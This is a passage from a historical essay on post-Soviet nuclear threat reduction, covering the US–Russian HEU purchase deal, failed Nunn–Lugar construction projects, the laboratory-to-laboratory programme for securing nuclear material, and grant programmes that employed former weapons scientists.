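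By the end of 2013 Russia had diluted all 500 tons, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Pavlov and Rybachenkov put Russia's revenue at up to $17 billion, of which about $13 billion went straight to the treasury. The Moscow Times (2013) quotes the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, giving the same total. *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2013) gives $8 billion, but that covers only purchases by USEC, the American company that carried out the deal. From 1996 USEC paid only for the enrichment, so Russia's sales of natural uranium to other companies probably explain most of the difference.

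American consumers benefited from the Russian uranium, which fueled about a tenth of their electricity for two decades. The losses were concentrated in the US uranium industry, which had fewer than 1,200 workers and now faced a large supply of competing material. USEC closed its enrichment plant in Ohio in 2000.

### Why the sale lasted

American uranium producers and enrichment workers nearly stopped the deal before it started. In November 1991 they complained that the Soviet Union was selling uranium below its fair value, and by June 1992 US customs was demanding a deposit of 116 percent on Russian shipments. Negotiators exempted the enrichment in diluted bomb uranium, but not the natural uranium, which made up about a third of the fuel's value. When deliveries began in 1995, the natural uranium piled up unsold at USEC, and Russia received nothing for it.

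Congress set a slowly growing sales quota in 1996, and a group of Western companies agreed in June 1998 to buy most of the uranium, but their agreement collapsed within a month. The US government was privatizing USEC, and the sale papers revealed large uranium stocks that threatened to push prices down. Russia had already begun interrupting its deliveries, and by the end of the year it was 9 tons of HEU behind schedule. The two governments rescued the deal in March 1999, the month NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over furious Russian objections. The US Energy Department bought two years' worth of the unsold uranium for $325 million and promised to keep it off the market for a decade. Russia could also take back any uranium the companies did not want.

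Officials, rather than the market, kept the deal going by intervening repeatedly with public money and changes to the rules. They did so because both countries would have lost something tangible if the deal had failed. By 2004 the fuel was meeting 45 percent of American demand. In Russia, the proceeds made up almost 3 percent of federal revenue in 1999, a year after the country's financial crash.

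Russian officials could also point to the money when nationalists attacked the uranium deal. In 1999 the chairman of a committee in the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, held a hearing on withdrawing from the deal, which critics called daylight robbery. Rybachenkov testified for the foreign ministry that Russia would still have some 700 tons of HEU by Western estimates, and that its nuclear industry badly needed the dollars. The Duma rejected withdrawal. Rybachenkov and Pavlov stress that Russia was a seller in the uranium deal, while Nunn–Lugar made it a recipient of American help. Both had worked for the ministries that ran the deal, so they were bound to favor it, but the timing supports them. Nunn–Lugar's umbrella agreement with Russia lapsed in June 2013, and the last uranium shipment reached the United States that December.

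Commercial interest also limited how much HEU Russia diluted. American experts wanted Russia to continue after 2013, but Rosatom, Minatom's successor, said its own reactors would need the remaining HEU. By then it had also won the right to sell ordinary reactor fuel directly to American power companies, up to a fifth of the market.

### Two buildings and their causes of failure

Elsewhere the programme paid for facilities that Russia turned out not to need, or was not ready to use. The best-known is a plant at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia for disposing of heptyl, a missile fuel. Russia had asked for help with the disposal, and in 1995 the Pentagon hired an American company to build a plant that would turn 30,000 tons of heptyl into industrial solvent. The plant was ready for testing in January 2002. Then, in informal talks with Russian space officials, the Americans learned that there was not enough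 heptyl left to run it, because Russia had been using the fuel to launch rockets.

Steensma (2003), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperative Threat Reduction and Non-Proliferation Programs*, told Congress that Pentagon auditors had found that the plant and its supporting services cost $94.4 million, part of $164.5 million for liquid propellant disposal as a whole. The agreement did not oblige Russia to supply any heptyl, and Americans had no right to inspect the tanks. Russian officials had said as early as December 1992 that they would use some of the fuel for space launches, though they expected to need only 3,000 tons. Less than a year later, the United States agreed to let Russia into the commercial launch business. No one at the Pentagon listed in the project plans the obvious risk that Russia would use the heptyl for launches instead of sending it to the plant.

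Between 1995 and mid-2002 Russia launched 102 rockets that burned about 12,500 tons of heptyl, less than half of the 30,000 tons the plant was meant to process. Steensma added that engine tests could have used more than 12,500 tons in the same period, so launches and tests together may account for most of the 30,000. Russia said it gave no notice because launch plans kept changing and notice might have disrupted the dismantling schedule. This is plausible, but Russia also had little reason to speak up while someone else was paying. The harm to American security was small because the fuel was out of the missiles either way.

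The other building was a fortified store at Mayak, in the Urals, for plutonium from dismantled warheads. Russia said it had nowhere to put the plutonium, and in 1992 the Pentagon agreed to help so that dismantling would not stall. Steve Fetter, a physicist then working at the Pentagon, remembers Mikhailov offering to build it himself if the Americans sent $400 million, and giving them a bank account number. The Americans preferred to manage the construction under their own rules. By July 2003 they had spent $303.6 million on the building and $69.2 million on containers, according to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Construction Projects* (2003). Congress had meanwhile halved the design to one wing with room for 25,344 containers. More than 6,000 containers for the cancelled wing were stored in California.

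Builders finished the store in 2003, but it was still empty in early 2006. According to Bunn, this was because the governments had not agreed on what the Americans could monitor inside, and Russia had apparently not prepared to process the plutonium into a form it could store there. As with the heptyl plant, nothing in the agreements obliged Russia to use what it was given. The delay also casts doubt on the original case for the store, because Russia was diluting 30 tons of weapons uranium a year by then, which suggests that it had kept dismantling warheads and put the plutonium somewhere else.

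A third project, a plant for destroying solid rocket motors, cost $99.7 million before Russia stopped it because it could not obtain the land. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) puts the loss from this and the heptyl plant at almost $200 million and says that the Pentagon tightened its management afterwards. The losses were serious but small compared with the $5.1 billion Congress had given the programme by 2003.

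### What the totals count

The Pentagon kept a scorecard. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces the final version, dated 31 May 2013:

| Item | Total by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 926 | 1,288 |
| Silos for these missiles eliminated | 498 | 652 |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 695 | 748 |
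| Missile submarines destroyed | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers eliminated | 155 | 155 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles destroyed | 906 | 906 |
| Trainloads of warheads moved | 616 | 829 |

Lugar liked to cite these figures, and an earlier version gave 7,514 warheads. Yet Bunn wrote in 2006 that the United States had not verified the dismantlement of a single Russian warhead, and that Nunn–Lugar had not paid for any. Both statements are correct because a warhead counts as "deactivated" once it has been taken off its missile or bomber, as crews did on the first day at Pervomaysk. It then went to a depot and, if it was in Ukraine, on to Russia. Russia alone decided what happened to it after that. The United States would pay for dismantlement only if it could verify the work, and the two sides never agreed on a way to do that without exposing design secrets.

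The warheads left Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in working order, although the Center writes in its summary that the programme "destroyed all the missiles and warheads" there.

The best evidence that Russia dismantled warheads in large numbers comes from the uranium deal. American monitors watched plants cut up highly enriched uranium from weapon components, and the total was enough for some 20,000 warheads. The monitors could not match the uranium to particular weapons, and some of it may have come from elsewhere in the stockpile. But once American power stations had burned it as fuel, Russia could no longer use it in warheads.

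Deactivating a warhead reduces the threat less than dismantling it, because the owner can put a deactivated warhead back on a missile. But the scorecard also lists hundreds of missiles, silos and submarines destroyed, and a stored warhead can't reach the United States without a missile. A warhead in a badly guarded depot may, however, be easier to steal than one on a missile in a silo, so removing thousands of them helped only if transport and storage were secure. By 2013 the programme had improved security at 24 storage sites.

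### Did American money pay for Russian weapons?

In the mid-1990s the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeated Senator Wallop's 1991 objection that the aid was fungible. It argued that American aid had eased the Russian military's budget problems and so freed money for the war in Chechnya and for new weapons. It wanted Congress to end the funding.

Aid frees up a recipient's money for other uses only if the recipient would otherwise have spent it on the same task. Ukraine could not have spent much, because in early 1994 its ministries had little or no money and its defence minister was asking the Americans for truck batteries, saws and diesel. Ukraine was not fighting in Chechnya, so aid for housing rocket officers in Ukraine did nothing for that war, though it might look like an ordinary subsidy to a military budget. Russia is a harder case because it had promised to destroy many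 of these weapons under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear arms, and would eventually have had to find some money to do so.

The Cato critique's objections are also in tension with each other. According to the critique, the programme had achieved very little by then, partly because so little of the money had turned into work on the ground. In that case it can't have relieved the Russian budget by much either. Most early aid came as American equipment and contractors. Equipment such as a crane in a Ukrainian port could not be used to pay soldiers, and it could have freed money only if Moscow would otherwise have bought it. Congress provided about $400 million a year for all the former Soviet states together, so even if every dollar meant for Russia had saved Moscow a dollar, Moscow would have gained less than $400 million a year.

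The heptyl affair is the best-documented evidence for the objection. The Pentagon spent $51.1 million on railcars, containers, cranes and other support for moving and storing missile propellant, and Russia used the heptyl in its space business. American taxpayers therefore probably helped to supply a commercial launch industry. That was a waste of public money, but it is very different from financing a war.

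The objection applies with more force to the uranium deal, which Cato's passage on aid did not mention. That deal did put cash into the Russian treasury, about $13 billion. Pavlov and Rybachenkov say that Russia spent part of the money on reactor safety, converting arms factories and cleaning up contaminated land in the Urals. They do not say where the rest went, and money is hard to trace once it enters a general budget. In 1999, when the proceeds reached almost 3 percent of federal revenue, Russia sent its army back into Chechnya. Buying anything valuable from a government strengthens its budget, but I would still make this trade because Russia gave up 500 tons of bomb uranium, enough for thousands of weapons.

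### What Russia would have dismantled anyway

Much of what the scorecard lists would have happened without American money, but later. START I called for cuts of roughly 5,000 warheads on each side. The 43rd Rocket Army emptied half of its SS-19 regiments before most of the American equipment arrived. After 2013 Russia took over the cost of dismantling its own missiles and bombers, so by then it could do the work alone.

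Russia still needed help in the 1990s, and it asked for more after the rouble collapsed in 1998. The programme mostly sped up the dismantling of missiles and submarines. Without it, the work would have taken longer, and the extra years would have fallen when control over the arsenal was weakest. Any figure for the years saved is a guess. Gorbachev's aide predicted in 1991 that dismantling would take 40 years, but he was assuming Soviet capacity for dismantling warheads, the one job the programme never paid for.

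The United States played a larger part in the return of Ukraine's warheads. Ukraine wanted compensation before it would commit to returning them, and neither Ukraine nor Russia could pay for the fuel. Without the $160 million and the uranium contract that backed it, the bargaining could have gone on for years while the warheads stayed in Ukraine.

The largest change that Russia would probably not have made by itself was diluting 500 tons of HEU. No treaty required it, and the process used up most of the enrichment work that the fuel was worth. Rosatom might eventually have used some of the uranium in its own reactors, as it said it would do with the surplus it kept after 2013. But in the 1990s, when a thief could get at Russian naval fuel by sawing through a padlock, most of the uranium would have stayed where it was if there had been no buyer.

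## Securing nuclear material through laboratory contracts

The uranium deal drew on dismantled weapons and took 20 years, so it did little to secure the HEU and plutonium in Russian institutes and factories, which needed better protection where it was stored. The Defense Department opened talks with Minatom about this in early 1992. After nearly two years, it had an agreement to improve security on one production line, for uranium not enriched enough to use in a bomb. American weapons laboratories began their own effort in the spring of 1994. By December, they and their Russian partners had put modern security around enough HEU for about three bombs at an institute in Moscow.

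### One fuel line in two years

Material security received about $10 million of Nunn–Lugar's first $400 million, according to Talmadge's *Striking a Balance* (2005), which draws on interviews with participants. In the government-to-government work, the Defense Department held the money, Energy had the experts, and State cleared their travel. A committee of the three departments had to agree on written talking points before American officials could say anything to Moscow. One senior official complained that this allowed only one significant exchange every few months. Changing a position meant reopening the argument in Washington, and negotiators treated every change as a concession, as they had in the Cold War.

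Russian officials had reasons to go slowly. Security officials had spent their careers keeping American spies out, and Bunn points out that nobody yet knew what would happen to an official who let Americans into a secret site. Accepting help was also a matter of pride, because it meant officially admitting that Russia could not guard its own uranium. Minatom and Russia's nuclear regulator also disagreed over who was responsible for guarding it.

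Bunn thinks the main problem was incentives. The mid-level officials who negotiated for each side gained nothing personally from better security, but they could lose their careers if the work exposed a secret or the money was misused.

In September 1993 the Defense Department and Minatom agreed on a model security upgrade at Elektrostal, a fuel factory near Moscow. The upgrade covered a line that made low-enriched uranium fuel for power stations, but not the thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium also held at the site. The Americans hoped that success with the low-enriched uranium would lead to work on the highly enriched uranium.

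In March 1994 the Americans proposed projects at two factories that made highly enriched uranium fuel. Minatom refused, saying that the subject was sensitive and that it wanted experience with low-enriched uranium first. That summer the Americans suggested a "quick fix", in which Russia would name the five or ten sites with the worst security and the United States would pay for repairs. Russian officials turned it down because they saw it as a request to reveal their security failings to possible spies while American companies took the money.

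GAO found that the Elektrostal building with the low-enriched uranium line also housed an HEU line, so the equipment in place by July 1995 did protect some bomb material. But by the end of September 1995 the formal programme had spent only $2 million in Russia, out of $27.5 million committed. Even if the work was worth twice that, as GAO had found for Nunn–Lugar projects generally, it was not much for three and a half years.

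### Measuring each other's explosions

The laboratories' relationship began with the problem of verifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each country suspected the other of cheating, and the United States had not ratified the treaty. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away, but President Reagan wanted a direct measurement. Technicians would lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb and measure the explosion's power from the speed of the shock wave along the cable.

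The two countries tried this in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Lab-to-Lab's *Timeline*, part of an archive of the cooperation, dates the American test in Nevada to 17 August and the Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, to 14 September. Both teams measured both explosions, and their results agreed well. They also worked together on devices to keep the cables from picking up classified details of the bomb. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

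The experiment put weapons scientists from the two countries in the same mess halls and instrument trailers. Mikhailov, who later became a minister, led the Soviet technical group. Don Eilers recalls in *Side-by-Side as Equals* (Los Alamos Science, 1996), a round-table discussion among staff of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, that Mikhailov told him about once sitting on a committee that picked American cities as targets. Mikhailov said the job would be harder now that he could put faces to those cities.

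Soviet scientists soon proposed joint research. One of them, Alexander Pavlovskii, built generators that use explosives to squeeze a magnetic field, making it very strong. Max Fowler at Los Alamos had followed his work since 1965, and in the early 1980s the laboratory spent nearly $300,000 copying one of the generators from published papers. When Pavlovskii later discussed the copy with the Americans, he asked why they had not ordered one from him. He proposed a joint programme in writing in 1989. The next year Soviet officials let Americans into Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, the two closed cities where the Soviet Union designed its nuclear weapons.

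The US government was slower to respond. Los Alamos sent the National Security Council a plan for step-by-step cooperation in December 1990 and heard nothing for about nine months. On 16 December 1991, Energy Secretary James Watkins asked his laboratory directors how to stop Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills abroad. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, suggested going to Russia to ask the scientists themselves.

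In February 1992 the directors of the two Russian laboratories visited Los Alamos and Livermore, the other American design laboratory. Two weeks later Hecker and his Livermore counterpart, John Nuckolls, went to Russia. At Chelyabinsk-70 the two sides drafted a list of joint projects, ranging from basic physics to the control of nuclear materials and the safety of weapons. Watkins approved the physics projects almost at once but held back the rest, because the departments running Nunn–Lugar had to agree to them first.

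This American rule kept the laboratories' own programme out of material security for the next two years. The laboratories probably could not have achieved much before then anyway. When Hecker asked his Russian hosts how they would check within a couple of hours that all their plutonium was still there, he got what he called a "stony silence".

The scientists started with physics. In October 1992 Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 signed contracts for two series of experiments in pulsed power, the release of stored energy in a very short, intense burst. Los Alamos paid $100,000 to test a large Russian generator and another $100,000 for five of Pavlovskii's generators, all from its own research budget. It paid only on delivery, so that nobody in Washington could complain that money had disappeared in advance. The first joint experiment took place at Arzamas-16 on 22 September 1993. That October a Russian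 team came to Los Alamos and helped measure how strong a magnetic field a high-temperature superconductor can withstand.

None of this protected any uranium, but each side learned that the other would keep its commitments. The risk of giving away secrets was also lower than it might seem. In Lab-to-Lab's *Science Collaboration*, Hecker recalls concluding from the 1992 visit that the Russians knew as much about nuclear weapons as the Americans did. The Americans still had to guard their national security secrets, but they did not need to worry about giving away scientific knowledge.

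### Six contracts in six weeks

In January 1994 Hecker and Vladimir Belugin, the director of Arzamas-16, signed an umbrella contract that settled the legal terms for future work and capped spending at $2 million. The laboratories could then start a new project with an order as short as two pages. Staff from both laboratories wanted to include material security, but Hecker still lacked permission. He had written to the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, early in 1993 that controlling nuclear material in the former Soviet Union was the most important national security issue her department faced, but more than a year later he had no real answer.

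In April 1994, Hecker spoke with Charles Curtis, the new under secretary of energy, who had just come from a congressional hearing where critics complained about nuclear thefts in the former Soviet Union and the stalled formal talks. Hecker proposed that the laboratories take on the problem, and Curtis agreed immediately. Hecker asked for about $2 million for that year and perhaps $10 million for the next, and Curtis promised to find the money.

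Steve Younger, who ran the joint physics work at Los Alamos, telephoned Radi Il'kaev at Arzamas-16 and asked whether a programme on nuclear material was possible. Il'kaev had to consult Moscow, and approval came after a single weekend. In June 1994, about six weeks after Curtis's decision, Hecker signed six contracts at Arzamas-16. Augustson and Phillips (1996), in *Russian-American MPC&A*, explain that the first five paid for separate parts of a computerized control and accounting system, and the sixth for joining them into a demonstration. The plan was to split the money roughly equally between Russian salaries, American salaries and equipment. According to Lab-to-Lab's *Nuclear Materials*, Hecker also signed the first contracts with Chelyabinsk-70 and the Kurchatov Institute that month.

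On this visit, Belugin admitted to Hecker for the first time that Arzamas-16 had a problem. Hecker asked how he knew that nobody was carrying plutonium out in a lunchbox. Belugin said it could not happen because the thief would face grave consequences. Hecker kept asking, and Belugin finally conceded that they would not know if someone did.

### Building 116

The contracts first improved security for real nuclear material in Building 116 of the Kurchatov Institute. The building housed two critical assemblies, experimental reactors that run at almost no power. Their fuel never becomes very radioactive, so it stays safe to carry. One reactor used tiny pellets and the other used balls the size of a baseball. There were thousands of these pieces, each containing a few grams of nuclear material. GAO reports a total of about 80 kilograms at a Kurchatov reactor site, evidently this one. That is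 roughly enough for three bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's figure.

In a 1994 photograph, the chain-link fence around the building is so overgrown that it is hard to see. Inside, a guard let people through with few checks. Bunn says he had a pistol, while Talmadge says he was unarmed. Either way, he could not have stopped a determined group, and he had no way to detect a pellet in an employee's pocket.

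Much of the remedy was simple. Workers cleared the trees and bushes, put up strong fences and gates, improved the lighting, and sealed the windows and every entrance but one. They installed cameras along the perimeter, with infrared sensors that detect intruders by their body heat. They put a "people trap" at the remaining entrance, a booth that checks a person's palm, badge and personal number, weighs them, and scans them for metal and radiation. If anything is wrong, it locks them in. Former weapons scientists from Arzamas-16 had founded the Russian company that developed the booth. The institute also counted all the fuel for the two reactors and put the inventory on a computer.

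According to *US/Russian Laboratory-to-Laboratory MPC&A at the RRC Kurchatov Institute*, Los Alamos paid Kurchatov for the accounting system, and Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, paid it for the physical security. Livermore began checking the fuel's enrichment from its gamma rays only in May 1995, so the first computer inventory probably relied on the institute's own records of what each piece contained.

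The physical work took about six months. Sandia National Laboratories reports in *Sandia Helps Former Soviet Union Protect Nuclear Material and Facilities* that the work finished in December 1994 and produced the first system to protect a significant quantity of weapons-usable material at Kurchatov.

It was also cheap, though the exact cost is uncertain. Talmadge says that the laboratories' whole first effort, including the work at Arzamas-16, cost less than $2 million. GAO records $1.6 million for the fiscal year ending in September 1994, but some of the autumn's bills may have fallen into the following year, when spending was much higher. The Energy Department later expected to pay $5 million to $10 million per facility.

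Building 116 was a small part of the problem even at Kurchatov. The laboratories had secured the 80 kilograms of nuclear material in that building, but a much larger stock at the institute had no fence of its own, and GAO's auditors reached it unchallenged in March 1995.

### Following a container through the system

The Arzamas-16 demonstration was more ambitious, and shows how the parts of a complete system work together. Russian staff designed and built it with American money, advice and equipment, and about half of its 39 linked systems were Russian. They focused on insider threats because a double fence about 40 miles long already surrounded the city. The system was a model for testing and display, and did not guard a working store.

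People and containers enter through different doors. Detectors screen each worker for metal and radiation, and readers check the worker's palm, badge and number. The computer then opens only the door that suits that person's job. Managers go to an office where they can follow the inventory on screen but cannot touch any material. Those who handle it work in teams of two handlers and a security officer. A team can get the key to a room only after all three members have identified themselves and the managers have given permission.

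When a container arrives, the team scans its bar code, compares it with the paperwork, weighs the container and inspects the seal. It also takes the container's "radiation passport", a quick reading of the gamma rays and neutrons the container gives off. The pattern differs from one container to the next, so replacing the contents with something of equal weight would change it. Before moving the container to another room, the team enters the destination in the computer and starts a timer. If the container does not arrive in time, an alarm sounds.

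In the vault, each container sits on a weight-sensing tray, and a computer compares camera images to detect unauthorized movement.

A slower, more precise measurement establishes how much material there is. Gamma rays show the proportions of the isotopes, and a neutron count then gives the mass of each. Soviet accounting had lacked this step. A system like this could have caught Leonid Smirnov, the engineer who stole HEU from Luch, at the exit, on the tray, or at the next inventory.

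Bunn says the full upgrades in Russia were typically meant to stop one insider, a modest group of armed attackers, or the two working together. They offered less protection against several employees covering for each other, who could still get material out.

### How the demonstrations spread

Senior American officials toured Building 116 in December 1994, during a regular meeting between Vice President Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin. In February 1995 Kurchatov showed the building to experts from Minatom sites across Russia. The Arzamas-16 model was running by January, and Mikhailov was so impressed that in May he had it moved to a conference room next to his office in Moscow. More than a hundred Russian and American visitors went through it in one day.

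Visitors saw that the systems worked, that a weapons laboratory could install one without giving away its secrets, and that the Americans were paying Russian staff. According to Bunn, managers from other sites then pressed their government for permission to join. Hecker described the method as "you work your government, we'll work our government", so Russians with something to gain were making the case in Moscow. They also brought the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, into the early planning, so it had less reason to block a project later.

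The programme soon reached much larger stocks. One hall at the Obninsk reactor institute held about eight tons of material, including the tens of thousands of uranium and plutonium discs that GAO had found uncounted. Six American laboratories began work there in November 1994. They installed a vehicle monitor at the outer fence, a detector at the building entrance that could sense a single disc, a mantrap further in, and cameras in the storage areas. They expected bar-coding every disc to take three years.

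Some buildings at the weapons laboratories were so secret that Russian law kept Americans out. In autumn 1995 the laboratories agreed to use "assurances" instead of visits. Russian officials would certify the work in writing, and Russian institutes would supply technical reports, photographs and videotape of the equipment in use. Work then began in the most sensitive buildings at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. Assurances are weaker evidence than an inspection, since a photograph cannot show that a detector stays switched on, but without them those buildings would have been left as they were.

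By the end of 1996 the lab-to-lab programme was working at nine sites. According to Talmadge's list, eight of them held more than a ton of HEU, and five of those also held more than a ton of plutonium. They included both weapons design laboratories and the Siberian Chemical Combine at Tomsk-7. The government-to-government programme had started work at 17 more sites, but most held little material, and one had only grams. The main exception was Mayak, where Russia stored tens of tons of civilian plutonium.

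| | Government-to-government | Lab-to-lab |
|---|---|---|
| Start of talks or approval | Early 1992 | April 1994 |
| First agreement on material security in Russia | September 1993 | June 1994 |
| First bomb-usable material protected | By July 1995, Elektrostal | December 1994, Building 116 |
| Spent in Russia by September 1995 | $2.0 million | $14.3 million |
| Russian sites with work under way by the end of 1996 | 17 more after Elektrostal, mostly minor | 9, mostly major |

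*Dates and site counts from Talmadge, Sandia and GAO; spending from GAO. The lab-to-lab figure includes the American laboratories' own costs.*

These are counts of sites where work had begun, and a site might have dozens of buildings. Much less material was actually protected than the sites held. President Clinton's science advisers estimated the stocks outside weapons at roughly 600 tons. Talmadge judged in 2005 that less than half of the loose material in the former Soviet Union was adequately secure, and the share must have been lower in 1997. According to the National Academies, the Energy Department was still listing basic gaps at the beginning of 1998, including missing portal monitors and accounting that could not detect a loss.

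American budgets for material security nevertheless grew from more than $40 million in fiscal year 1995 to almost $115 million in 1997.

### How much of the speed came from the route

Thefts explain much of the change in Washington but less of the first approval in Moscow. Curtis met Hecker just after the hearing on stolen material, and without that hearing he might not have overruled two years of policy. The thefts at Luch and in the Northern Fleet had not made Minatom any more flexible in the formal talks, and police made the seizures at Munich and Prague after Hecker had signed the first contracts. Those seizures may well have helped the programme expand in 1995.

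Russia's weakness helped in two ways. The government was so disorganized that Mikhailov, who was close to President Yeltsin, could approve the work more or less alone. The laboratories were also desperate for money, and in August 1993 Belugin had told Younger that his staff were not receiving regular salaries. Minatom was just as poor when it rejected the quick fix, but Nunn–Lugar money went mostly to American companies. The laboratory contracts paid Russian scientists, so the need for money made them more attractive.

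Minatom's decisions in 1994 are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the minister, the finances and the danger of theft stayed the same. Minatom refused the formal proposal on highly enriched uranium in March, approved the laboratory contracts in the spring, and rejected the quick fix in the summer.

The formal negotiators, however, wanted access to Minatom's HEU, whereas the laboratories first asked Arzamas-16 for a model. Kurchatov's Building 116 did contain HEU, but the institute had been independent of Minatom since 1992. By the time the laboratories were working with Minatom's own bomb material at Obninsk, the ministry was becoming more willing to work with the formal negotiators too. In January 1995 it agreed to open five important sites to them.

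A better idea on the formal side deserves part of the credit for that. In 1994 the Americans offered to show Russian experts how they guarded plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, if Americans could see the equivalent at Mayak. Russia accepted, and the security chief at Mayak said he had orders to show exactly as much as the Russians had seen at Hanford. The equal exchange spared Russian officials the humiliation of the quick fix. But Rose Gottemoeller, who handled Russian affairs at the National Security Council, credited the laboratories. She recalled that Minatom began approaching the Americans after it saw the results at Kurchatov.

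American rules also slowed the formal programme. It had to follow Nunn–Lugar's "buy American" rule and insist on rights to audit the aid, while the laboratories could buy Russian equipment and pay for finished work. Progress was slow even in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which wanted help and had little interest in protecting Soviet secrets. In January 1996, GAO expected no completed upgrade at any of their sites with bomb-usable material before the middle of that year, a delay that Russian suspicion cannot explain. The Energy Department took over the formal programme in fiscal year 1996 and began running it more like the laboratories' own. Most of the programme's 17 additional sites date from that year.

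The famous six weeks also followed a long period of preparation. Ron Augustson and Mark Mullen of Los Alamos had been discussing computerized accounting with Il'kaev and two of his colleagues since 1992, as part of the formal plans for the Mayak plutonium store. Mullen once sketched a complete system for them on a paper napkin at a seminar funded by Nunn–Lugar. When Curtis gave his approval, the same people could move quickly because they already had a design and knew who would build it, thanks partly to conversations that the slower official programme had paid for.

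Most of this history comes from the people who ran the laboratory programme, and they had reason to blame bureaucrats. Joseph Pilat, a Los Alamos participant, warned his colleagues that Russian officials were at least as responsible for the deadlock as American ones. Pentagon officials objected to how GAO's draft report compared the laboratory and formal programmes and called them complementary. Their objection was reasonable on the choice of sites, because the formal programme was mainly responsible for civilian facilities, which tended to hold less material.

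The laboratories protected their first bomb-usable material in Russia about seven months before the formal programme did. Their larger advantage was that they could reach places formal negotiators could not. In 1995 they were quietly working out how to protect material at Russia's four plants for assembling and dismantling warheads. Then the two governments decided to write a joint report on nuclear security for Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin. The State and Defense Departments insisted on including the laboratories' tentative plan before the Russian scientists had won support for it at home. Officials across the Russian government saw it for the first time and struck out the four plants. The laboratories did not get a written commitment to work there until the winter of 1997–98, and the two presidents never received a final report.

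## Paying weapons scientists for civilian work

Locks and detectors could stop a scientist from stealing plutonium, but not from taking his expertise to another country. On 14 February 1992, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Secretary of State James Baker visited Chelyabinsk-70 and announced a centre that would give weapons scientists peaceful work. The Energy Department later added two programmes. All three were based on the assumption that a scientist with a decent income at home had less reason to work for Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

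### The fear of emigration

The Soviet atomic ministry had employed 1.1 million people, but few of them could design a bomb. Mark Kramer, a Harvard specialist on Russia, collects the estimates in Sokolski and Riisager's *Beyond Nunn-Lugar* (2002). Mikhailov, the head of Russia's atomic ministry, Minatom, said that 2,000 to 3,000 of about 15,000 senior nuclear weapons scientists did the most sensitive work. American intelligence estimated that around 2,000 people knew weapon design intimately. Including chemical, biological and missile experts, an estimated 60,000 to 75,000 people were of concern.

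As late as 1996 some of these scientists earned less than $50 a month. That October the director of Chelyabinsk-70, Vladimir Nechai, killed himself, and employees in the weapons complex went on strike at least twice over unpaid wages. Gerber (2012), in *From Crisis to Transition*, mentions reports of nuclear physicists on hunger strike or looking for work as tram operators.

Iran was reportedly offering biologists up to $5,000 a month. The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) reports that two American journalists found Iranian business cards at former biological weapons institutes near Moscow in 1998. Two people told the journalists they knew of about half a dozen colleagues who had travelled to Iran. The offers gave Washington a concrete reason to worry, although the trips did not prove that anyone had done weapons work there.

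In a 1992 survey, 46 percent of scientists, engineers and managers at Russian nuclear weapons facilities said they were interested in working abroad. The most experienced were not, and those who wanted to leave mostly hoped to go to Western Europe, North America or Israel. Kramer concludes that the West had little to fear from them. This may be too optimistic, because when respondents to a later survey were asked where they would refuse to go, only 24 percent named Iran and 16 percent North Korea.

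### Grants, company partnerships and jobs in closed cities

The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow gave research grants. According to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed the founding agreement in 1992, with $75 million in initial funding, but it did not take effect until March 1994, and then only provisionally. A sister centre opened in Ukraine.

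GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) explains how a team got a grant. The scientists wrote a proposal, perhaps for a cancer drug or safer reactors. Their government had to approve it and certify their weapons expertise. American officials then checked that the project would not support weapons research, and outside scientists judged its merit. Reviewers wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team.

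The centre paid the money straight into each person's bank account, free of tax. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. Their institutes could receive at most 10 percent of a project's cost for overheads such as heating.

This was by far the largest of the three programmes. The National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center* counts about 74,000 participants since 1994, in about 2,760 projects that cost more than $860 million. Most of the work was part-time. In 2000 the average participant spent 59 days on it, which at the senior rate paid about $1,200, roughly what an average Russian earned in a year. A scientist could therefore earn a useful income from the grants without leaving his old job.

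The Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention tried to turn weapons skills into products that companies could sell. It began in 1993–94 and had committed about $110 million by the end of 2000. In the first stage, an American national laboratory and a former Soviet institute looked for a promising technology. In the second, an American company joined and matched the government's contribution with cash or staff time. In the third, the business was supposed to support itself. By October 2007 the programme had listed 447 first-stage projects, 479 second-stage projects and only three third-stage projects, according to GAO's 2007 audit.

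GAO reported in 1999 that the programme had spent 63 percent of its funds in the United States. The department later required at least 65 percent of each project's funding to go to recipients in former Soviet countries.

The United States and Russia agreed in September 1998 to set up the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which was meant to bring new employers to the closed cities. Russia said it wanted a smaller weapons complex and would need 30,000 to 50,000 civilian jobs for the workers it let go. The programme offered business training, bank loans and commercial space in three cities, including Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, but did not pay scientists directly.

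GAO found that by December 2000 the Nuclear Cities Initiative had spent $15.9 million, 70 percent of it in the United States, and that its projects employed about 370 people. About half of the projects were not designed to employ weapons scientists and paid for things such as medical equipment and school exchanges. Minatom's first deputy minister complained that he needed about 1,500 new jobs a year and had expected Russia to receive 65 percent of the money. He added that the slow progress strengthened Russian officials who thought the Americans were really after weapons data.

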